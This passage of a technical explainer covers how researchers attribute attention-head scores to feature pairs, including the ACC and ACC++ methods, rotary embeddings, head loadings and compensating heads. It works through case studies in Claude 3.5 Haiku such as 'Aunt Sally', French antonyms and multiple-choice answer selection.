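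A head can also have an order of priority. For example, a head could attend to an aunt's name if there is one, and otherwise to any other name, by giving aunts' names a score of 8, other names 4 and all other tokens 0. With one token of each kind of name and five other tokens, the aunt's name gets 0.98 of the attention and the other name 0.02. Without the aunt's name, the other name gets 0.92.

The other name scores 4 in both prompts, with the same list of feature pairs. The "otherwise" rule comes from the gap between two pairs' scores, not from any single query-key pair. A researcher who saw only prompts without aunts would describe the head as attending to names. Ranking the virtual weights of different key features against the same query feature would reveal the order of priority. But the priority isn't absolute, because with 50 other names in the text, all scoring 4, the aunt's name would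 get only 0.52 of the attention.

### Measuring a position against all its rivals

Inspecting every competing position by hand is impractical in a long text. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) use a method called ACC to look for the cause of an attention weight automatically. Their summary, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, states the problem as a counterfactual. Given that a head attends from one token to another, the goal is to find the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. A component is a token embedding, an attention head or an MLP layer.

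They replace the softmax with a measure that they call relative attention. It is the score of the chosen position minus the average score of the others. With $n$ positions available,

$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_{ik}.$$

This measure is linear, so it splits exactly into contributions. For "Sue" it is 3.5 − 0.25 = 3.25, of which the Mary pair contributes 2, the aunt pair 1 and the query bias 0.25. The query bias contributes only 0.25 because it also raises the score of "Bob". A constant added to every score contributes nothing.

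Relative attention is also positive whenever a position gets more than $1/n$ of the attention, the share it would get if the head attended to all positions equally. Such a position has an $e^s$ above the average $e^s$, which is never below $e$ raised to the average score, so its score is above average. The converse doesn't hold. With scores of 1, 2 and −5, the first position has a relative attention of 2.5 but a weight of 0.27, which is less than a third.

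To search for the subspace, Franco and Crovella use the singular value decomposition of the QK circuit, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple matches:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\, (x_i^\top u_r)(v_r^\top x_j).$$

Each term compares one direction on the query side, $u_r$, with one direction on the key side, $v_r$, and $\sigma_r$ sets the strength of the match. Usually only a few of these terms matter for a given pair of tokens. In a 2024 precursor, the two researchers applied this sparse decomposition of attention to circuit tracing. ACC takes the smallest set of terms that add up to the relative attention. It then divides the contribution of this subspace among the earlier components and keeps the smallest set of components whose contributions add up to the total.

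Unlike QK attribution, this method requires no SAE, because the directions come from the head's own weights. Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces were consistently small, and that removing the signals they found changed the model's performance while leaving the residual stream almost the same. They also found signals responsible for attention sinks, the default tokens that a head attends to when nothing matches. Tracing these signals helps explain the default case of a priority rule.

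However, a weakness of relative attention is that it counts every competing token equally, whereas the softmax depends most on those with the highest scores. Suppose "Sue" scores 3.5 and 100 other tokens score −10. If one of those tokens rises to 3.5, the weight on "Sue" falls from almost 1 to 0.5, but its relative attention falls only from 13.5 to 13.37.

ACC++, the successor method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works with the softmax itself. Its candidates are combinations of one earlier component and one singular direction. For each candidate $r$, it records the contribution $C_{rk}$ to the score at every key position $k$. It then applies integrated gradients, a general method for dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. Here that means multiplying all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, and adding up each candidate's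 effect on the weight along the way:

$$\text{credit}_r = \int_0^1 A_{ij}(t)\left(C_{rj} - \sum_k A_{ik}(t)\, C_{rk}\right)dt.$$

The bracket is the candidate's contribution at the chosen position minus its average contribution across the row, weighted by attention at that stage. A candidate that adds the same amount everywhere gets no credit, but one that lowers the score of a strong competing position gets positive credit, even if it contributes nothing at the chosen position. In the story with "Jack", the negative pair would get about 0.22 of credit for the attention to "Sue". The formula therefore reveals inhibition without a search of the other lists, at least for an attention weight a researcher has already chosen.

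Without "Jack", the same formula gives 0.368 to the Mary pair, 0.184 to the aunt pair and 0.041 to the query bias. These add up to 0.593, the difference between the actual weight of 0.926 and the one-third that "Sue" would get from equal attention. In the saturated version, where each pair contributed 6, each would get about 0.33 instead of appearing irrelevant. These credits depend on the convention of raising all the scores together from zero, and a different path could divide the same total differently.

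ACC++ next removes candidates in order of credit, recomputing the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. The threshold is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5 divided by the number of positions, a range in which the distribution of attention weights bends in the three models examined. The choice of constant can change the explanation. If we applied the procedure to the feature pairs in the example, a constant of 2.5 would set the threshold at 0.833, and removing the Mary pair would be enough. A constant of 1.5 would set it at 0.5, and the explanation would also include the aunt pair.

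Working with the real softmax made the circuits much smaller. These are the average sizes on the indirect object task:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

ACC++ also forms its candidates differently, so the softmax may not account for the whole reduction. Most of the resulting signals used a single singular direction.

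Since nobody trained these directions to be interpretable, they need labels. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* used a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model to check whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. The share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing means only that the description does better than chance, and the paper calls the labels suggestive, not conclusive.

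The method also explains only one side of the comparison at a time, either parts of the query or parts of the keys. To label a signal, it has to calculate which direction on the other side would match it best, whereas QK attribution gives both sides directly.

One trace shows how hard it can be to separate inhibition from attraction. GPT-2 Small is given the text "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" with the automatic label "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal onto the final "to", and a name mover then matches the two and attends to "Kelly". The paper describes the head that writes onto "to" as suppressing "Jack", but in the trace it raises the score of "Kelly". Either change can shift the softmax's split of attention between the two names in the same way, because that split depends only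 on the difference between their scores.

### How distance changes a match

So far, the virtual weight of a feature pair has not depended on the positions of the two tokens. This is correct for models like GPT-2, which add a position embedding to each token's vector at the start. Position is then one more component of the residual stream, with its own terms in the list, as in the Othello example. Rotary position embeddings don't change the residual stream, but change how the query and key are compared.

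A rotary embedding divides the query and the key into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad R_\tau = R_i^\top R_j.$$

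Rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so $R_\tau$ depends only on $\tau = i - j$, the offset in tokens between the two positions. For any one pair of positions, the matrix in the middle is fixed, so the score is still bilinear and still the sum of all nine kinds of term. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for ordinary attention. They note that rotary embeddings add positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain, but they expect the basic approach to extend to all the common designs they know of.

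What changes is the virtual weight, which is now a curve. For query feature $f$ and key feature $g$ it has the form

$$V_{fg}(\tau) = \sum_m \rho_m \cos(\varphi_m - \theta_m \tau),$$

where $m$ runs over the pairs of coordinates, $\theta_m$ is the speed at which each one turns, and $\rho_m$ and $\varphi_m$ depend on the two features. Suppose a match relies on a single pair of coordinates that turns by 0.1 radians per token, and has a weight of 1 at distance zero. At 10 tokens its weight is 0.54, at 16 it is almost nothing, and at 31 it is close to −1, so the same two features now push attention away. If the pair turned by 0.001 radians per token instead, the weight at 31 tokens would still be above 0.999.

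In the worked example, a Mary pair that relied on the faster rotation would contribute 1.08 instead of 2 when "Sue" was 10 tokens back. If nothing else changed, the attention to "Sue" would fall from 0.926 to 0.833. In a real model, virtual weights add up many rotations at different speeds, so they needn't vary so regularly with distance. But we can't tell from a single number from one prompt how much the pair would contribute at another distance.

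Rotary embeddings also undo some of the cancellation that made score differences simple. The term that pairs a query feature with the key bias now contains $R_\tau$, so it varies from one key position to the next. The added 5 would no longer be harmless: it could become a preference for nearby tokens or distant ones. Likewise, a feature that is equally active at positions $j$ and $k$ leaves a remainder,

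$$a_f^{(i)} a_g \left(V_{fg}(i-j) - V_{fg}(i-k)\right).$$

"Any name" could therefore favor "Sue" over "Bob" just because "Sue" was closer. A head may need an effect like this to work. Kamath and colleagues found that heads connecting "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt" match first names with titles. They expect "Sally" to attend to the most recent title when a text has several, but they left the effect of position to future work. The feature pair explains why a title attracts attention, but not why one title attracts more than another.

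ACC had handled rotary embeddings with a separate matrix for each offset. ACC++ moves the rotation into the vectors instead. In this notation, it replaces $x_i$ by

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q x_i,$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, and treats the key side in the same way with $W_K$. Multiplying $\tilde{x}_i$ by $W_Q$ gives $R_i W_Q x_i$, exactly the rotated query that the model uses. The original matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ can then serve for every distance, so a head needs only one singular value decomposition. This works when the query and key matrices are well-conditioned, meaning that the calculation doesn't magnify small numerical errors too much, and measurements on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B supported that assumption.

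This change moves the effect of distance from the matrix to the vectors, so one feature now has a different vector at every position. To list virtual weights without a prompt, a researcher must still choose an offset or draw the whole curve. The earlier prediction that "Carol" would score 1.5 is likewise limited to distances where the aunt pair and the general preference for names keep the weights they had in the original story.

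## Finding which heads carry an influence

QK attribution explains one score at a time, for one head and one pair of positions, and even a short prompt produces far too many scores to read. On a 20-token prompt, each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads computes 210 scores, one for every pair of positions it can compare. That makes 30,240 scores with thousands of terms each, and most of these scores have little to do with the model's answer. To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally", a researcher first needs to find the heads that carried information about "Sally" to the end of the prompt.

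Attribution graphs are a better place to start than large attention weights, because a head can attend strongly to a token and copy nothing relevant from it. An edge in the graph already measures how much a feature on "Sally" contributed to the answer, so the researcher only needs to divide that edge among the heads.

### Why edges are hard to divide

In a graph built from transcoders, two connected features can be many layers apart. At each layer in between, the earlier feature's influence can pass through one of the attention heads or stay in the residual stream, so $L$ layers with $H$ heads each give $(H+1)^L$ possible routes. For 16 heads and 4 layers, that is $17^4 = 83{,}521$ routes.

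This count ignores the intermediate tokens a route can pass through. One head might copy information from the fifth token to the ninth, and a head in a later layer might copy it from there to the fifteenth. If the two features are 10 tokens apart, counting every possible choice of intermediate tokens raises the number of routes to almost 20 million.

The sum of all these routes is easy to compute. With attention patterns frozen, each layer's heads and residual connection together form a fixed linear map, so a program can pass the source feature's direction through one layer at a time without listing the routes. Similarly, you can compute $(a+b)(c+d)$ by doing the two additions first, without writing out the four products. A program can also compute the total passing through any one head, but a route through two heads would count towards both of their totals, so the totals would not add up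 to the edge.

Kamath and colleagues describe the full breakdown as computationally difficult, and cross-layer transcoders don't avoid the problem. The researchers suggest that a search algorithm might find the important routes, but they leave that to future work.

Another option is to retrain the model to use fewer attention links. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add an on/off gate to every link and penalise open gates, while holding the prediction loss close to its original value. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, only 0.44% of the links stayed active, and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287. Across their experiments, the circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads. However, the explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original may have spread the same work over many more heads.

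### Features at every layer

Kamath and colleagues change the graph rather than the model. They place features at every layer, which they call "checkpointing", so that each edge spans a single layer. Any route along an edge between two positions then goes through exactly one head, so a layer with 16 heads has only 16 contributions to compute. Several heads can still contribute to the same edge. The graph still has an enormous number of long chains, but a researcher can follow them one edge at a time and read the features at every step.

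They experimented with three kinds of features for this purpose:

- **Multi-token transcoders** replace each attention layer with features that linear combinations of heads carry between positions.
- **SAEs on attention outputs** add features after each attention layer, alongside the transcoder features for the MLPs.
- **SAEs on the residual stream** describe the whole stream at every layer.

Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs because the alternatives accumulate error. When features replace each layer's output separately, each replacement adds its own error to the stream, and they found that error nodes then dominated the attributions. An SAE on the stream decomposes the whole stream again at each layer, so each layer has only one error term per position.

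In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues found that their attention-output SAEs explained between 69% and 92% of the variance, depending on the layer, and their MLP transcoders between 73% and 94%. Their residual-stream SAEs explained between 85% and 99%, though they did worse in deeper layers. These percentages allow only a rough comparison, since the residual stream and a single layer's output vary in different ways.

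With this choice, influences through MLPs are no longer linear. A transcoder gives two features a fixed weight, but with SAEs on the residual stream, the original MLP sits between the features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use gradients, which measure how the target would respond to a tiny change in the source. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. If a feature supplies an input of 3, the gradient is 1 and the feature gets an edge through the neuron. On a prompt where the feature supplies only 1.5, the gradient is 0 and the edge disappears. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such edges may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt being studied.

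Residual-stream SAEs also bring back the objection He and colleagues raised in their Othello research, because each edge now connects features from two different dictionaries.

### Head loadings

Consider a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The edge between them has a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP, and a part that the residual connection carries unchanged. The attention part is a sum over the heads in the source's layer:

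$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ij}.$$

Each term is one head's loading on the edge. The activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ measure how strongly the two features are present. The vector $W_O^h W_V^h d_s$ is head $h$'s output for the source feature's direction, and its dot product with $d_t$ measures how far that output points along the target feature's direction. This dot product depends only on the weights of the model and the SAEs. The attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ scales it by how much the head attended from $i$ to $j$ on this prompt.

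The formula differs from the one for transcoder graphs, which uses the target's encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues ignore the SAE's encoder because they regard it only as a tool for inferring activations, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model. A loading therefore measures how well a head's output lines up with the target feature, not exactly how much the head raised the feature's activation.

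In the "Mary Sue" example, suppose a "Sue" feature on the token "Sue" has an activation of 2, and a "say Sue" feature on the final "Mary" has an activation of 3. Head A, from the earlier calculations, puts 0.926 of its attention on "Sue". Head B puts even more attention on "Sue" but copies little of the "Sue" feature. These numbers are again invented.

| | $a_s a_t$ | OV factor | Attention | Loading |
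|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.5 | 0.926 | 2.78 |
| Head B | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

Head A carries about 90% of the attention part of the edge, although head B has the larger attention weight. The two activations are the same for both heads, so only the OV factor and the attention weight affect the ranking.

A loading identifies a layer, a head and a pair of positions, so a researcher can use it to look up the corresponding QK attributions. For head A, these include the Mary pair and the aunt pair. We can also combine the two calculations. Removing the Mary pair lowers the attention weight from 0.926 to 0.629, so if nothing else changes, head A's loading falls from 2.78 to 1.89.

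A loading can be negative if a head writes against the target's direction. Two heads with loadings of 3 and −3 would cancel, making the attention part of the edge zero, so a researcher who kept only strong edges could miss both heads.

Loadings also describe only the run that took place and don't predict what would happen if a head stopped attending. Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings in their experiment on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, and had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect a "hydra effect", in which heads in later layers compensate for those that stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect.

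### Earlier tracing in GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues had already combined the two steps in May 2024. They first trace an output back through OV circuits and transcoders with attention patterns frozen, dropping any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold. They then select the attention that matters in the remaining graph and break its scores down into contributions from feature pairs. Earlier attention layers can also influence the features in those pairs, so they can repeat the procedure.

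One of their examples shows the whole process on a text that mentions "WebM" twice. A feature on the second "Web" raised the logit of "M". One "M" feature on the first "M" supplied 35% of that feature's activation, and seven related features supplied another 33%. Most of this passed through head 1 in layer 5, so they expanded that head's attention score. The largest terms paired a "Web" feature on the query side with "token after 'Web'" features on the key side. Head 2 in layer 2 had supplied most of these key-side features by attending to the previous token. They traced that head's attention to features that collect information from the position embeddings. The frozen-attention graph for "Aunt Sally" lacked these steps for explaining where heads attend.

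They also calculated the equivalent of a head loading. For features that are active inside square brackets, they found that an average of 83.8% of the contribution from an opening-bracket feature passed through a single head, head 1 in layer 1. This head attends to brackets regardless of the current token, and they attribute this mainly to a bias term.

Ge and colleagues evaluated their circuits by adding up contributions in the linear graph, without intervening on the model. They consider this an advantage because compensating heads can't distort the result. But the sum can't show whether the model would behave as predicted if one of the features changed. They also warn that their analysis might not generalise beyond the inputs they examined.

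Another method for GPT-2 Small, recursive direct feature attribution, appeared around the same time. It starts from an SAE feature on an attention layer's output. With attention patterns frozen, the feature's input splits into contributions from each head and each source position. The researcher picks an important position, splits the residual stream there into SAE features, and finds which earlier layers wrote them. If one of those is an attention layer, the researcher picks a feature from its output and repeats the process. The trace ends if it reaches an MLP, because the method doesn't include transcoders.

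The project behind this method also used its SAEs to study indirect object identification. Earlier research had found that heads pass information about the repeated name's position to the name movers, but had not determined what that information was. The SAE features suggested that it was whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

To test this, the researchers changed the names and added filler text, both at the start of the prompt and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They then inserted the resulting outputs of two attention layers with induction heads into the original run. This preserved about 93% of the model's preference for the right name, measured against a run with those outputs set to zero. Changing only "and", to "alongside", preserved only about 43%. Because the researchers intervened on the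 model, this is stronger evidence than that of Ge and colleagues, who found similar "and" features by tracing alone. The result also refines Makelov and colleagues' finding that one name mover relies on the order of the names, because in "Mary and John" the first name is also the one before "and".

The project then followed these features through another head's OV circuit and into a name mover's QK circuit. Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention score across 100 prompts, while all the terms with an SAE error explained only about 15%. The pairs lowered the score of the name after "and" when that name was repeated, which made it the wrong answer, and raised it when the name before "and" was repeated, which made it the right answer. The heads that earlier researchers had described as inhibiting the repeated name therefore sometimes promote the other one.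 The project could not trace the whole circuit because the attention-output SAEs were too inaccurate in the first layer and the later layers.

### Open-source tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for attribution graphs two months before Kamath and colleagues published their method. Kamath's group later invited others to add support for attention to the library. In a joint review with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open-source models.

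The *circuit-tracer* library computes direct effects between transcoder features, error nodes, tokens and logits. Its list of capabilities from spring 2026 includes neither head loadings nor QK attribution. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the library, still freezes attention patterns.

Since at least April 2026, an alternative has been available on the website Neuronpedia, which can generate graphs with attention nodes for one open model, Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The OpenMOSS team, to which Ge and colleagues belong, developed the method. Selecting an attention node shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. These nodes are units that the team trained to replace the model's attention layers, so the graph does not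 give loadings for Qwen's own heads.

Anthropic published the interface of its attention-head viewer in May 2026, with demonstrations on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 1B. The viewer shows QK attributions and a matching breakdown of what a head copies, but users have to write the server that computes these for any other model. The release also leaves out a function that ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. Even that function would put head B ahead of head A in the example above, because it ranks by attention weight.

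## What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues tried head loadings and QK attributions together on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a handful of prompts. Three of the prompts came from earlier Anthropic research, in which attribution graphs with frozen attention had missed the most important step.

They call these case studies first attempts, and they don't say how many prompts they tried or how often the method worked. The nearest figure comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that the older graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warned that their published examples were successes and therefore a biased sample. The same caution applies to these case studies, which can show that a mechanism operates on one prompt but not how often the method would find one.

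### What steering can test

The new tests change a feature where chosen heads read it, on the query side or the key side. In the "Aunt Sally" test, for example, the rest of the model, including the OV circuits of the same heads, still receives the original feature. Changing a feature throughout the model doesn't by itself show that it works through attention, because the feature could affect the answer in other ways.

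The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let $C_g$ be the total contribution of key feature $g$ to a score, and suppose a researcher multiplies the feature's activation by $\alpha$ on the key side only. If the normalisation factor stays the same, the new score is

$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + (\alpha - 1)\,C_g .$$

In the worked example, the "aunt's name" feature contributes 1 to the total score of 3.5 for "Sue". Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature and lowers the score to 2.5. Setting it to −2 lowers the score to 0.5, because the feature now subtracts 2.

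This change in the score follows from algebra, so observing it is not evidence for the explanation. The experiment tests whether those heads' attention affects the answer, and whether the answer changes as we would expect from the feature's label.

Steering only the queries or only the keys also can't isolate the effect of a single query-key feature pair. $C_g$ includes the key feature's interactions with everything on the query side, so removing "aunt's name" from the keys disrupts both its match with the query's aunt feature and any interaction with the query bias. This kind of experiment can show that a feature matters to the heads' attention, but not which of its interactions are responsible.

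### "Aunt Sally" in two steps

For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the frozen graph showed "Sally" features feeding the answer "Sally". Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how the second "Aunt" token received information from "Sally", and how "Sally" had earlier received information from the first "Aunt".

The researchers began at the end of the prompt and traced the inputs to the "Sally" logit and to "say Sally" features on the second "Aunt". A small set of heads carried these inputs from the "Sally" token. The QK attributions suggested that the heads combine two heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles.

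This is looser than the textbook account of induction, in which the query contains a feature for "current token is X" and the matching key contains one for "token after X" (in the notation of Anthropic's HeadVis paper). The two accounts would differ on a story with both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob. A feature for "token after 'Aunt'" would be active only on "Sally", but a feature for names of aunts and uncles would also be active on "Bob", so the heads would need another query-key feature pair to choose between them. Kamath and colleagues don't report trying such a prompt. Anthropic did find looser matching elsewhere in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in induction heads that match across languages, antonyms and kinship terms, including "aunt" with "uncle".

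To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings between the two tokens. They scaled the "Name of Aunt/Uncle" features on "Sally" only in the QK circuits of those heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

Since the features remained available to the rest of the model, the effect must have begun with a change in where those heads attended. The model's new answers were still aunts' names, so the intervention had removed the link to this particular aunt without simply breaking the model.

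The experiment doesn't separate the two heuristics. "Sally" is the only name in the prompt, so a strong preference for names in general should have kept some attention on it after the aunt features were gone. Perhaps that preference is too weak to produce the answer alone, or perhaps the steering outweighed it. Kamath and colleagues saw the change when they "steer negatively", and a feature pushed below zero would also work against the general preference.

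The pruned graph had many edges between the first "Aunt" and the "Sally" right after it. Most connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same few heads carried nearly all the strong edges. The attention scores of these heads came mainly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with "title preceding name" features on the key side. The title features are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

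These heads appear to use the content of the two tokens, whereas in the textbook account a head can attend to the previous token purely by position. But "Aunt" is both the previous token and the only title in the prompt, so a head would attend to it either way. Kamath and colleagues set positional effects aside and report no intervention on this step.

The connection between the two steps is also partly an inference. The earlier heads write "last token was Aunt" onto "Sally", and the later heads read "Name of Aunt/Uncle" from it. The first feature plausibly helps produce the second. A researcher could check this by blocking the earlier heads and seeing whether the aunt features on "Sally" disappear.

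### Heads that compensate

The "Aunt Sally" result required steering roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues attribute the need to steer this many to later heads compensating for those that stop attending. In GPT-2 Small, that share would be about 4 to 14 heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays professionally, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt. They then measured how strongly every other layer directly promoted the original answer.

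Disabling attention layer 18 in one example made attention layer 20 promote the answer much more strongly, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers that had been pushing against the answer pushed less. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this redundancy.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes and found that later components compensated. They used text from the full training distribution rather than a set of similar prompts. The later components usually restored only part of the lost effect. How much they restored varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected.

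In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough once Kamath and colleagues froze the other heads' attention patterns. We would expect this if later heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the steered heads stop.

Freezing attention patterns blocks only the compensation that works through them. Rushing and Nanda trace part of the repair they observed to the final normalisation factor and part to small sets of neurons, and both can respond while the patterns stay fixed. So the heads that still needed steering might all have carried the answer in the original run, or some might have been needed to overcome other kinds of repair. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these reasons contributed.

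The version with frozen patterns also tests a more artificial model. It shows what the steered heads contribute when the other heads can't react. The first version shows what is needed to change the answer when the other heads can react. Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study of compensation to future work.

### Two matches in "Aunt Mary Sue"

When the aunt is called Mary Sue, the QK attributions for the answer "Sue" contain both the literal match of the textbook account, between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'", and the looser match between features for names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms between them are weak, which is the reason for treating the two matches as independent.

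Adding two matches could help the model in a text with several people called Mary. If the story also mentioned Mary Poppins, then with the invented numbers from the worked example, "Poppins" would get 2 from the literal match and 0.5 as a name, for a total of 2.5. "Sue" would still get 3.5, so the head would give it about 2.7 times as much attention. With the literal match alone, the head couldn't distinguish them.

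Kamath and colleagues report no steering on this prompt, so the evidence for two separate matches is the list of contributions. The list shows that both matches raised the score, but not that the answer depended on both. If the attention weight was close to its maximum, either match alone might have been enough.

### The opposite of "petit"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (The opposite of "small" is ") with "grand", French for "big". Lindsey and colleagues had studied this prompt and its English and Chinese equivalents with frozen attention. Their graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not what turned one into the other.

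The researchers knew that antonym features on the last token contributed to the answer. They suppressed these features and put in synonym features taken from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. The model then produced a synonym in the appropriate language. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as they were on the English prompt, although the answer began to change at about four times.

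The antonym features controlled the answer, but the graph had no link from them to "large". Lindsey and colleagues inferred that the features acted by changing where attention heads attended, and called this interaction "invisible to our current approach". One hypothesis was that the model has "opposite heads", which reverse the meaning of what they copy.

Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". The features that affected these heads' attention included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. The researchers concluded that the model combines at least two mechanisms.

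Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to answer "grand". It started to predict "petit" itself, or words with similar meanings such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

This fills in much of what the older graph lacked. The earlier swap changed the antonym features directly, which could have affected the answer in many ways. Steering the query side is more specific, and the result supports the inference that these features work through attention. The wrong answers also fit this explanation, because the model still produced a French word related to "small", as if the meaning had reached the end of the prompt by another route without being reversed.

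The experiment provides less evidence about the reversal itself, because the QK circuit determines when a head reads from "petit", while the change from "small" to "large" would have to happen in the OV circuit. A head that reverses meanings needs a condition like "opposite" in the query, or it might reverse adjectives in ordinary sentences.

There is separate evidence that such OV circuits exist. The online post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines the OV circuits of attention heads on a chosen set of words, in models of various sizes and architectures. It reports heads that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". This makes the opposite-head hypothesis more plausible for Claude 3.5 Haiku but doesn't confirm it, because the post examines other models.

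### Choosing option B

The multiple-choice prompt is a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The frozen graph linked "B" features on the option to the answer but did not show how the model chose that option over the other two.

Kamath and colleagues had already suspected a mechanism with four steps:

1. The model copies information about the label "B" onto the token "1945".
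2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a query feature interacts with "correct answer", so a head attends to "1945" and copies the information about "B".
4. This information leads later heads to attend to the "B" token.

The QK attributions support the third step. A fairly small set of heads carried the relevant edges. According to Anthropic's HeadVis paper, "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" on the query side matched "correct answer" on the key side. The query bias also contributed. Kamath and colleagues conclude that these heads tend to attend to correct answers at all times, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

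The researchers tested this by steering "correct answer" features on the key side in three ways: lowering them on option B, lowering them on B while raising them on A, and lowering them on B while raising them on C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

Moving the feature is a better test than only suppressing it. Suppression could disrupt the answer for many reasons, but raising "correct answer" on a different option should produce a particular wrong answer. The test is imprecise about location, though, because the steering for each option ran from the start of its content to the start of the next option's content, which included the next option's label.

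Kamath and colleagues can explain why the model attended to an option marked as correct. The main remaining question is how it recognised 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features on the same token that represent 1945 as the end of the war with "end of World War 2" features on the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace most of this historical comparison.

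Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later test of the mechanism on 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. The model's answer-selection heads had higher attention scores on the correct option and copied the correct letter. At one of these heads, the weight between the "correct answer" key feature and the query feature for needing an answer was far above the average for 1,000 random feature pairs.

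The researchers then put a statement of harmful intent before each question, and accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. But other feature pairs in the same heads lowered the attention scores, and the heads often attended to the wrong option. So we can't predict the answer from the "correct answer" feature alone, because attention depends on the sum of all the pairs. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

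A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, makes a more general objection. A token in these models can receive information only from earlier tokens, so if the options come before the question, their tokens can't carry a "correct answer" feature. Yet some models can still answer when the options come first. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 91.8% in that order, compared with 98.6% with the question first.

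The post then ranks heads by their direct contribution to the correct answer, for three combinations of Llama model and question type. Nearly the same heads appear for both orders, with the top heads in the same sequence. The post concludes that "correct answer" features can't be the main mechanism for either order.

A feature on the options can't explain every multiple-choice answer, so the first half of this argument is sound. The second half assumes that the same heads imply the same mechanism, but a head can match more than one pair of features. If the question comes first, the key can contain "correct answer", but if the options come first, the query could contain information about the end of World War II and match the content of "1945" directly. A list of heads wouldn't distinguish these cases, and according to the post itself, a correct-answer mechanism could use the same heads as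 the other one.

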